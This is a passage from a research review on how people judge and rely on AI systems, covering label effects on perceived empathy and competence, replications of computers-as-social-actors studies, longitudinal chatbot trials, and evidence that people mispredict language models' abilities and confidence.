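People rated machines as less competent than humans who did the job equally well. The average rating of a human partner was higher than about 68% of the ratings of machines (g = −0.46). Yet people relied on the two about equally. The interval for this behavioural trust excludes even a small effect in either direction, and in a Bayesian analysis the data were about 13 times more probable if there is no difference than if there is one. The same analysis was inconclusive for self-reported trust, so the label may lower it slightly.

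The competence result is less secure than its narrow interval suggests. Zhou and colleagues included studies in which the partners differed in voice and appearance, because experimenters often use these to make the supposed identity believable. In some studies, one group therefore saw a robot and the other saw a person, so the groups differed in more than what they had been told. Where appearance differed, the gap in perceived competence was −0.61. In the eight studies that matched appearance, the gap was −0.17, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.09. The label alone may therefore lower perceived competence moderately or not at all. The gap in likeability shrank from −0.54 to −0.06 when the partners looked alike.

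People also seem to judge machines more harshly when they imagine an encounter than when they have one. In studies where participants only read about an encounter and said how they would react, they rated machines much lower than people on qualities such as rapport, empathy and attention to their needs (g = −0.71). In the twelve studies with a live partner, the difference was 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.23. Hypothetical studies may measure people's opinions of machines in general, which can differ from their opinions of a machine they have just talked to.

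Most of the machines followed fixed rules, used earlier kinds of machine learning, or were "Wizard of Oz" systems, which a hidden person operates. No study of generative AI met the criteria, and most studies involved a single short encounter. Zhou and colleagues present their results as a benchmark from before generative AI that researchers can compare with responses to newer systems.

A larger set of marketing studies also shows this contrast between opinions and behaviour. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms. Customers tended to think less well of automated agents than of human ones, but chose or bought from both to a similar degree. Buying is only a rough measure of trust, since a customer who wants the product may buy it from a seller they think little of.

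### Feeling heard by a language model

Experiments on emotional support have used language models to test understanding, the capacity at the centre of the ELIZA story. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied who wrote a reply separately from who participants believed had written it. Replies from an AI made people feel more heard than replies from humans did, but people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, a paper on a related question, points out that people therefore felt equally heard by both when the labels were accurate. The benefit of the AI's better replies and the penalty for the AI label roughly cancelled out.

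Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants in which an AI wrote all the replies. When people believed a human had written a reply, they rated it as more empathic and supportive and had more positive and fewer negative feelings. The pattern held across several language models and reply lengths.

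In the first of these studies, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply supposedly written by either an AI or another participant. Zhao (2025) repeated the study in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, a Stanford class project with a newer model and 272 people. Participants found the replies highly empathic under both labels, giving them an average of 9.2 out of 10 when labelled human and 8.5 when labelled AI. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original.

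Empathy includes understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring about the person, and these can be rated separately. Zhao found that the label clearly lowered ratings of sharing and caring, while the drop for understanding was smaller and not statistically significant. The sample was too small to settle whether understanding is really different. But Rubin and colleagues found the same pattern in one of their studies, and across their experiments the label effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared emotion and care. People seem readier to believe that a machine understands their situation than that it feels anything about it.

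The more participants in these experiments suspected that an AI had helped write the supposedly human replies, the less empathic they found those replies. The suspicion itself may have made the replies seem less empathic, or people who found a reply hollow may have inferred that a machine was involved. Zhao's smaller replication did not reliably find the relationship.

The benefits of confiding in someone may not depend much on whether people think the listener is human. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited emotionally and psychologically whether they thought the partner was a human or an AI. Weizenbaum's secretary could likewise have found it helpful to type to DOCTOR, whatever she believed it was. In research that Ong and colleagues (2026) review in *AI-Generated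 Empathy*, however, people given a choice still tended to prefer human empathy, even when they had to wait for it or sometimes rated the AI's words higher.

### Arguing with a chatbot about COVID-19

The label can also affect how far a conversation changes someone's mind. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a language model. They told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a person, such as a journalist or a communication student, but gave the model the same instructions either way. The researchers expected the AI label to make people more open to correction, because losing an argument to a machine should be less humiliating and a machine might seem impartial.

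They found the opposite. Compared with a control group, participants' confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.9 percentage points when the partner was labeled an AI and by 13.8 when it was labeled human, a difference of 5.9 points (interval 2.6 to 9.2). Participants also considered the partner less neutral when they thought it was an AI.

Part of this gap may arise because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they had talked to a human, roughly a third of those who had received the human label. The excluded people resembled the rest in age, education and initial belief, but someone who doubts an experimenter's story may also be hard to persuade of other things. Boissin and colleagues had earlier used a similar method with conspiracy theories of all kinds and found no meaningful difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about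 the source when the subject is their health, or that attitudes to chatbots had become more negative between the two experiments.

### Protection or a new bias

Telling people that their partner is a machine most clearly changes how far they treat it as a fellow being. They share less with it, attribute less intention to it, put less effort into the relationship and find less care in its words. The label has a smaller effect on how competent they think the partner is, and that effect may be close to zero when the human and machine partners look the same. It hardly changes how much people rely on a partner that performs well.

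Whether a lower rating is a mistake depends on what people are rating. If they are judging something contained entirely in the words, identical words deserve identical ratings. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study in which readers judged therapy transcripts more harshly once they knew an AI had produced them, rating them below human transcripts even for factual correctness. Learning who wrote a sentence can't make it less correct. It may give readers a reason to check the sentence more carefully, but then their lower rating reflects suspicion rather than an error they found.

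Ratings of care are different, because they concern the writer as well as the text. When a friend writes "I'm so sorry", part of the value is that the friend is sorry. Someone who believes that programs feel nothing therefore makes no error of reasoning in valuing the words less after learning that a program produced them. That belief is widespread, though this does not make it true.

A label can also be useful evidence about what a partner will do next. A person who makes a sensible point about a flashlight could probably answer a question about it, but the partner in the desert conversations could not, because its replies came from a table. One student asked why the partner had ranked an object fourth, which it had no way to answer. The students who expected a program made fewer deferential remarks, a category that included such questions, so in this respect the label made their behaviour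 better suited to what the partner could do. But it did not noticeably lower their estimate of the partner's expertise, which they would have needed to judge before taking its advice.

In the COVID-19 debates, the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory, so participants who resisted it because it was labeled an AI kept more of a belief they had reason to give up. If it had argued for the theory, the same resistance would have protected them. These experiments measured how much people discounted a machine, and most held its performance constant. In Zhou and colleagues' studies, the human and the machine performed equally well, so it was reasonable to rely on them equally. Comparing equally good partners cannot show whether people would have relied less on a machine that performed badly.

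## The view that social responses fade as a technology becomes familiar

Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour, and the best-known ones date from the 1990s, when few people had met a computer that behaved socially. If people treat a machine like a person only while it is new to them, experience might keep them from overestimating its understanding even when being told it is a machine does not. Reeves and Nass expected no such change, because brains do not evolve within a few decades. Nobody repeated their politeness experiment closely enough to check until 2022.

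### Repeating the politeness experiment

Heyselaar, a communication researcher at Radboud University, ran a direct replication, keeping as close as possible to the original procedure and materials. The 132 participants were 23 years old on average. Heyselaar used the published scripts for the same lesson and test, including the computer's praise for its own teaching. Afterwards, 74 participants used the computer that had taught them to rate the session, and 58 used an identical one in the next room.

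In the replication, both groups gave an average rating of 5.7, so the standardized difference between them was practically zero (d = −0.03). In the original study at Stanford, the average was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one. Ratings on the same computer also varied less from person to person at Stanford, but not in the replication.

With samples of this size, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 0.3 standard deviations. That rules out an effect close to the original, which was about 1.5 standard deviations, but not a small one.

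Heyselaar concludes that people no longer treat desktop computers as social actors. But the effect may always have been smaller than it seemed in the 1990s experiment with twenty Stanford students. That experiment and one from 2022 are not enough to tell a real decline from an early overestimate.

Heyselaar names three other limits. The replication used a modern Dell workstation because the original model was unavailable. It tested only one of the many social rules the Stanford group had studied. Participants used to cloud storage may also have assumed that the two computers shared data, and so might have been polite on both.

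The last possibility deserves more attention than it has had, because both groups gave ratings as high as those of the supposedly polite group in the original study. If politeness had disappeared, one might expect both averages to drop towards 4.5. This is only a hint, since Dutch participants in 2022 may use a rating scale differently from Stanford students in the 1990s. Researchers could easily test the possibility by telling half the participants that neither computer was connected to anything.

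### Is novelty the explanation?

The Stanford participants used computers daily mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that commented on their answers and congratulated itself was new to them. Heyselaar therefore suggests a novelty effect, in which people respond strongly to an unfamiliar technology and then lose interest. For example, children taught by robots at first learned more than they did from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. On this explanation, people's responses depend on how used they are to a device behaving socially, and experience with the device in other roles makes little difference.

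Heyselaar supports this view by sorting earlier conceptual replications, which tested the same idea with a different technology or task. Researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005, to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, and to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. They found no such responses to a text-based chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021.

The division between new and familiar technologies is loose. Few people in 2003 had chatted with a program. Robots were hardly familiar in 2021 either. In *One size fits all?*, Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) lent small robots that year to 32 people, none of whom had interacted with a social robot before. If a researcher decides whether a technology was new after seeing the result, the explanation can fit almost any result. It needs a separate measure of familiarity, such as hours of use.

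### Scripts for machines

A rival revision holds that people still respond socially to technology but have learned new ways of doing it. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, start from the idea of a social script, a remembered pattern for how a certain kind of encounter goes, such as ordering a beer in a bar. They argue that after years of using voice assistants, chatbots and similar devices, people have scripts specifically for machines and no longer have to borrow the ones they use with other people. They argue that people follow these new scripts just as mindlessly.

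This would explain why people often treat machines differently from other people, even if they have not thought about the difference. Gambino and colleagues cite as evidence studies in which responses changed systematically with experience. Over two months, users of a smartphone assistant came to trust it and see it as a partner. Children's social responses to robots weakened over time.

But people who were thinking carefully about a machine would also change their behaviour systematically as they learned more about it. Gambino and colleagues acknowledge that participants in some earlier experiments may have recognized the partner as a machine and deliberately treated it as one. They also leave the actual scripts for later research to identify. Until researchers specify a script in advance, they can count nearly any regular behaviour as one. They could test the two explanations by distracting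 people while they talk to a chatbot, which should partly disrupt deliberate treatment but leave a mindless habit intact.

The three accounts make different predictions about someone who has used a chatbot every working day for a year:

- **The original social-actors account.** She should be as polite to it, and as susceptible to its praise, as on the first day, because the social cues have not changed.
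- **The novelty explanation.** Typing to it should have become more like filling in a form, and she should criticize it as freely to its face as anywhere else.
- **Machine-specific scripts.** She should still act from habit, but the habits should be ones she learned with chatbots. She might skip greetings, reword a question where she would have argued with a colleague, and mention things she would tell no colleague.

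These predictions leave open whether a user knows what the chatbot can do. She may have stopped typing "please" but still expect it to remember last week's conversation. Her script for using the chatbot can even include overestimating its understanding, if she has learned that its answers are usually right and no longer checks them. Labeling the chatbot as a machine would not interrupt that habit, because it is already a habit for dealing with machines.

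### Websites, robots and chatbots

Experiments with other technologies do not consistently support one account. Gambino and colleagues list studies of smartphones, navigation voices, robots and chatbots that support the original account. But Pfeifer and Bickmore (2011), in *Is the Media Equation a Flash in the Pan?*, cite an experiment in which a researcher's photograph on a web survey did not lead people to give more flattering answers about sensitive topics.

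Some of the disagreement may come from the strength of the cues. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, propose that a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice or a humanlike shape can each trigger a social response alone, while weaker cues, including written language, sometimes fail to. They cite a study in which people at first let a short robot come closer than a tall one, but the difference faded over three weeks of repeated trials. If responses to weak cues fade sooner, one would expect to see this first with a text-only desktop tutor. But on this view, the tutor should have been unreliable at triggering social responses even in the 1990s.

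Experiments with robots can easily miss a social response. Nientimp and colleagues used a task in which a participant picks one of three objects, say two blue pens and a black one, before a partner picks from the rest. Taking a blue pen is considerate because it leaves the partner a choice of colours. The 32 participants kept a small robot called Cozmo at home for three days and played with it for at least 20 minutes a day. They rated it as more humanlike at the end than at the start, but at neither point were they more considerate towards it than when they chose without a partner.

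One reason may be that a robot has no use for a pen. Other participants rated the value of the task's usual objects at 5.8 out of 10 for a human and 1.3 for a robot. When Nientimp and colleagues replaced them with objects such as cables and routers, which people considered about equally valuable to both, 200 new participants made considerate choices, with no detected difference between human and robot partners. The earlier indifference may therefore have been a sensible judgement about what robots need, which leaves little reason to think it arose because robots had lost their novelty.

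*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) comes close to a direct test of whether responses to chatbots change over time. It reports a near-replication of a 2019 experiment by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen on customer-service chatbots that write in a personal, conversational style. The style again made people feel more strongly that they were dealing with someone, which improved their attitude to the brand, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2019. The style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed.

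The novelty explanation predicts smaller effects, but they are also common in replications generally, because striking results are more likely to be published. Chatbots also improved so much between the two experiments that participants in 2026 may have judged the same friendly style by a higher standard.

Inconsistent measures also make the findings hard to compare. In *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)*, Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues (2025) surveyed 81 studies of virtual agents from 2013 to 2018 and counted 89 questionnaires, 76% of which appeared in only one paper. When one team finds a social response in 2016 and another finds none in 2021, the two may have measured different things.

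### What changes over weeks of use

Following the same people over time avoids comparisons between decades, but it tests the narrower idea that a person gets used to a particular system. Pfeifer and Bickmore had 25 people aged 55 to 68, nearly all women, talk to an animated exercise counsellor at home for six weeks. After each conversation, participants reported how long they had walked the day before, either to the counsellor or on a plain text screen, while a pedometer recorded their steps. People like to report behaviour they are proud of, so the researchers counted it as a social response when participants were more likely to log in after a day of more walking. By the end, this tendency had almost vanished in the text group and had grown in the group that reported to the counsellor.

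This suggests that familiarity can strengthen or weaken a social response, depending on the cues. The evidence is weak, however. The groups were small, they had the same conversation with the counsellor, and they decided whether to log in before they reached the one question that differed. People who reported to the character were also more accurate, which is odd if they were keener to impress it.

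Much larger trials now exist for language models. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of the same model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that the versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants rated their experience on scales from 0 to 100.

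At the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the colder versions more than they had at first. Their ratings of helpfulness changed little.

The trial also measured fairly directly how much understanding people credited to the AI, by asking whether they felt connected and understood and whether they thought the AI was aware of their thoughts and feelings. These ratings fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warmer ones. Familiarity therefore reduced this kind of credit, but only by about five points between the first week and the fourth, which was half the roughly ten-point difference between the warm and cold versions. The sadness people felt when conversations ended rose by 1.9 points a week, mainly in the last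 week, when they were about to lose daily access.

Kirk and colleagues did not test how much the model had understood, so the drop could have made people's views more accurate or less. Their results do show that feeling understood, finding a system useful and being attached to it can change in different directions. A user who becomes less impressed by a chatbot's understanding may be no less inclined to return to it or accept what it says.

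People's desire for company also seems to matter as much to how they see a chatbot after three weeks as after one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people either to use the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 78 who completed the study with Replika, those who wanted company more on the first day tended to see more humanlike qualities in it, with a correlation of 0.34 after one week and 0.38 after three. If experience corrected wishful impressions, the correlation should have weakened.

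Guingrich and Graziano also describe earlier longitudinal studies with opposite results. In a study by Croes and Antheunis, 118 people had seven short conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks, and came to like it less and confide in it less. Chandra and colleagues asked people to use newer chatbots, such as ChatGPT, for social and emotional conversations over five weeks, and the participants grew more attached to the chatbots. Mitsuku predates today's language models, so both improvements in chatbots and the emotional topics that Chandra and colleagues set may explain some of the difference.

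### Whether language models restart the process

If people respond socially to a technology because it is new, fluent chatbots should bring back the social responses that desktop computers no longer produce. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people in Singapore to spend five days chatting with ChatGPT as they would with a friend, using a standard prompt to make it friendly, and another five days keeping a journal, in random order. On a 0 to 100 scale of perceived empathy, which included items on understanding, participants rated AI 67.8 on average after chatting and 51.6 after journaling (d = 0.74). Their ratings of trust (d = 0.08) and perceived intelligence (d = 0.01) hardly differed.

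Ho and colleagues took no measurements beforehand, so the higher empathy score is relative to the journaling week, not to a starting point. One survey after five days also can't show whether the impression was still growing or already fading. The result is compatible with the slow decline Kirk and colleagues observed, because people could immediately rate a newly friendly chatbot as more empathetic and then gradually lower that rating somewhat. In both studies, judgements of ability varied much less than impressions of understanding.

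Language models keep changing, which is another reason to doubt that people will get used to them as they may have got used to desktop computers. The Stanford tutor used the same few lines of praise in 2022 as in the 1990s. But when Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for how strongly they behaved as if seeking a relationship with the user, they found an average increase of almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. As people tire of one level of warmth, developers release models with more of it.

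Most of this research concerns liking, warmth and attachment. Petrasch and Jucks (2026) ran a clearer test of whether people credit a machine with too much understanding. In *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, they asked 327 German-speaking students about imaginary conversations with ChatGPT's voice function. In one, a chatbot tells a student that the cafeteria is open for another half hour. She finds it closed and says to the chatbot, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The chatbot has no way of knowing that the doors were locked, and the remark was recorded in a neutral tone.

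Across six such stories, participants said the chatbot would take the remark as sarcastic in 35.8% of cases. When the story ended well and the same remark was sincere, the figure was 1.4%. They were apparently crediting the chatbot with knowledge that only they and the student had. Almost three quarters of the participants used language models several times a week or more, but neither experience nor frequency of use detectably affected their answers.

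People make the same mistake about other people, so it need not come from treating a machine as human. Petrasch and Jucks had no group that judged a human listener, and their sample included so few novices that they could have missed a modest benefit of experience. Participants also seemed less sure of what the chatbot understood when they had to choose its next reply, since they expected it to apologize for the wrong information in only 17.7% of the sarcastic cases. Still, if regular use taught people what a chatbot can and cannot know, it should have removed this kind of error.

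### Evaluators who meet a new model every few months

People who test or compare AI models for a living are more familiar with them than almost anyone else, but they should not count on this familiarity to protect them. The charm of a warm manner seems to fade most reliably, but it fades over weeks, and an evaluator who spends an afternoon with each new model works entirely in the period when that charm is strongest. Kirk and colleagues similarly conclude that the short-term preferences typically used to train AI overestimate how engaging people will later find a relationship-seeking model.

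Experience with one model might carry over to the next, so that a veteran evaluator is unmoved by friendliness from the start. The four-week trial did not test this, because each participant used only one version throughout. None of the participants in these studies were professional evaluators, who have more practice and more reason to be careful.

Even if social responses to a model did fade for good, knowledge of what the model can do would go out of date. An evaluator who has learned that one model misreads long tables may keep distrusting how its successor reads them after the developers have fixed the fault. She may also overlook a new fault in something the old model did reliably. More experience with the old model may make her more confident in both mistakes.

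## The view that knowing what a system is does not show what it can do

On a fourth view, people usually misjudge machines by guessing badly about what they can do. An evaluator who distrusts a new model's reading of tables because its predecessor misread them can make this mistake while knowing that both models are machines. People who use or test language models seldom forget what they are dealing with, but they have to infer from a few answers what else a model can do, and they do this as they would for a person. Someone who solves a hard problem can usually solve easier ones, and someone who explains a concept well can usually apply it. These inferences fail when a system's abilities follow a different pattern, and remembering that it is a machine does not correct them.

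### Why a short exam works on people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so one good question is enough to expose the error.

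Let an interpretation of a concept be a function f that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. Let F be the set of interpretations that people hold. An exam is a good test of people if no f in F other than f* agrees with f* on all the exam questions. Passing the exam shows only that the candidate agrees with f* on those questions. To conclude that the candidate has understood the concept, an examiner must also assume that the candidate's interpretation belongs to F. This assumption is safe for a human student but is not guaranteed to hold for a language model.

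Inferring that a system can solve easy problems because it can solve hard ones relies on a similar hidden premise. People learn arithmetic before calculus and use it in calculus, so a correct calculus answer is good evidence that they can add. A language model may not have acquired its abilities in that order.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use an invented example to show how this can make a more capable model less reliable in use. Two models can do all arithmetic. One can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees it solve a multivariable problem concludes that it can do mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, so a third of its answers are wrong. The user of the weaker model has seen it fail at calculus, gives it only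 arithmetic, and gets no wrong answers.

### Guessing the next answer from the last one

Vafa and his colleagues studied how people generalize from a language model's answers. They asked respondents how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The respondents knew throughout that the answers came from a language model. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to keeping track of footballers who swap positions.

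For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, they often cited difficulty. One respondent wrote that "the LLM had a problem with an easy question". Another wrote "This question is just math, it should know", which is a belief about computers rather than people. That belief was a poor guide to Llama-2, one of the models in the study, which correctly worked out a quantity in an economics problem but failed a line of basic arithmetic.

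The researchers then scored eight models by how well people could predict their successes. They could not ask people about every pair of questions, so they trained a smaller language model on the survey to estimate what people would have expected. A model gets b points for each right answer and α(1 − b) for each wrong one, where b is the expected chance of a right answer and α sets how much wrong answers matter. The researchers divide the total by the highest possible score. At α = 1, GPT-4 scored highest, with 0.569. At α = 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, GPT-4 scored lowest, with 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, with 0.392.

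This reversal is small. At α = 99 the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, and it implies that people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of success on the questions it failed, against about 61% for Alpaca. Some difference is to be expected, since people expect more of a model on the second question when it gets the first one right, and a better model does so more often. It matters more that the estimated expectation was above 60% for the failed questions of all eight models.

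A small additional study compared predictions about models with predictions about people, using school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Respondents knew that some answers came from AI and some from humans, but not which. When they were more confident that a person would get the next question right, that person usually did better, but the relationship was much less clear for the models. This supports the idea that people's inferences suit other people, though only fifteen people supplied the human answers.

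Other evidence on difficulty is mixed. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarizes experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people projected a human sense of difficulty onto a language model. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected the same result in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* but did not find it. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. Failures on simple diagrams should have lowered bids more, but the average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, which was not a significant difference. Perhaps the pattern of failures was so clear that participants didn't need to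 rely on assumptions about people.

The number of failures had only a small effect on bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure and 21 cents after five. A fall in the success rate from 90% to 50% lowers the expected value of a similar attempt by 20 cents, but people lowered their bids by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected a different success rate from the one they saw.

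People also carry expectations from one task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a scripted AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and set its accuracy separately for each. When people's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as fast as probability theory prescribes. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together even after seeing that they don't. Some of this is sensible, because a model that does one thing well is often good at others, but people are slow to drop the assumption when it fails.

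### Defining a concept and failing to use it

GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and correctly, but when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it answered that the words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend, and set out to measure how common it was.

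The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. When the models had to produce an example that met certain conditions, or edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept, they failed 40% of the time. When they had to say whether something was an example of the concept, they were wrong in a little over a quarter of cases, compared with half for random guessing.

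No group of people took the same tests, so the study does not show how often a human who can define a sunk cost also fails to spot one. Students do sometimes recite definitions they can't use. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answered this objection with a stricter exam, which a model passed only if it also classified several examples correctly. Even then, its success on ten further examples was only modestly easier to predict than from the definition alone.

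They also asked each model to judge examples it had just produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, hardly ever did, so at least this form of the problem may be fading.

*TempoBench* (2025) describes a related gap. When leading models followed a system's rules step by step, they got 75% to 96% of the steps right. But when they had to name the conditions an outcome depended on, no more than 66% of the conditions they listed were necessary. A teacher who watched a student trace every step of a process would expect the student to be better at naming what the outcome depended on.

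*CogGym* (2026) gives more direct evidence on the assumption behind human exams by comparing people's judgements in published psychology experiments with those of recent models. When new participants repeated the experiments, their answers accounted for 84% of the variation in the original answers, while those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 62%. A judgement that differs from people's may still be correct, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a model's mistakes will resemble theirs.

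### The gap between a model's confidence and its users'

A long, confident explanation from a person is some evidence of knowledge, because people find it hard to give one about a subject they know nothing about. A language model can produce one on almost any subject. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects users.

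When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. The researchers measured the model's confidence by the probability of the option it chose, and used a similar measure for short answers. Users don't normally see these numbers. In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

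The researchers measured discrimination by pairing right answers with wrong ones and counting how often the right answer had received the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs, and users' estimates were higher for it in about 59% or 60%. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, these figures correspond to a d' of about 1 for the models and about 0.3 for the users. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic did no better than others.

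Users also overestimated the accuracy of the answers to the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers picked them so that low and high model confidence were about equally common, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Anyone who expected the accuracy of an everyday chatbot would therefore have been overconfident. The wide spread of confidence levels may also have made the models' confidence look more informative than it would be on ordinary questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain why users did so little better than chance.

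A second experiment, with 179 people, varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, and the shortest just stated the answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, users' estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Users' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

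This remedy needs wording that tracks accuracy, but the confidence stated by newer models does so only loosely. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence averaged 88% while their accuracy was 79%, with a wider gap on harder questions. Stated confidence is also higher for a model's own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), some wrong answers received near-zero confidence when a user had proposed them, but up to 60% when the model had. Training on the choices of raters who prefer confident answers may be one cause.

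A more accurate model's stated confidence is not necessarily a better guide to whether its answers are right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated, though two of the models did better than the human tester. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on one narrow task, guessing which of several answers a seventeen-year-old had written, and found that for five of them, stated confidence gave no useful indication of whether the guess was right.

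### The Riemann hypothesis and the registration deadline

Current systems show how much a machine's abilities can differ from a person's. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Rubinstein explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

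Less than a month earlier, a nonprofit had published a test of how seven AI services answered questions about the American midterm elections. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or misstated a fact, and that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The error rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude.

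A person who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis could surely read a registration deadline on a county website. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the two results may involve different versions of Claude, and an expert guided the mathematical work. McQue (2026) reported the findings in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, along with Anthropic's statement that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said the ordinary website gave comparable results.

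These differences help explain the profile, though. A proof checker rejects every faulty step, so a model can try again until the proof holds. No similar check stops a model from giving a voter an outdated deadline. Deadlines also change and vary by state. How hard a task is for such a system may have little to do with how much schooling a person would need for it.

### When the credit is deserved

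These findings could be true of older models and matter less each year. The main experiments by Vafa, Mancoridis, Steyvers and their colleagues used models from early 2025 or before, and no one seems to have published replications with current ones. If a model gets nearly everything right, people who see one right answer and expect another will nearly always be correct, however poor their reasoning. People who credit such a model with understanding physics are not overestimating it if its further answers support that judgment.

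In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined six collections of test problems on which leading models seemed to be struggling. Faults in the problems or their official solutions accounted for 63% of the apparent errors that the experts audited. On the corrected problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% in every collection. Anyone who had taken the original scores as proof that the model did not understand physics would have underestimated it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how consumers also underestimate algorithms, discounting their advice on tasks that seem to need human judgement even where algorithms often do better.

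The reply is right about a great deal, and it shows that general suspicion is not a safe policy. But the 90% figure counts a problem as solved if any one of four attempts succeeds. If a model had the same chance p of solving each problem on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would solve a problem at least once in four tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which reaches 90% when p is about 44%. Real attempts at a problem tend to succeed or fail together, so GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on a single attempt is probably well above 44%. Still, a person who can solve a problem today can generally solve it again tomorrow, whereas evidence that a model can solve a problem is not enough to show that its next answer will be right.

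### Calibration, one task at a time

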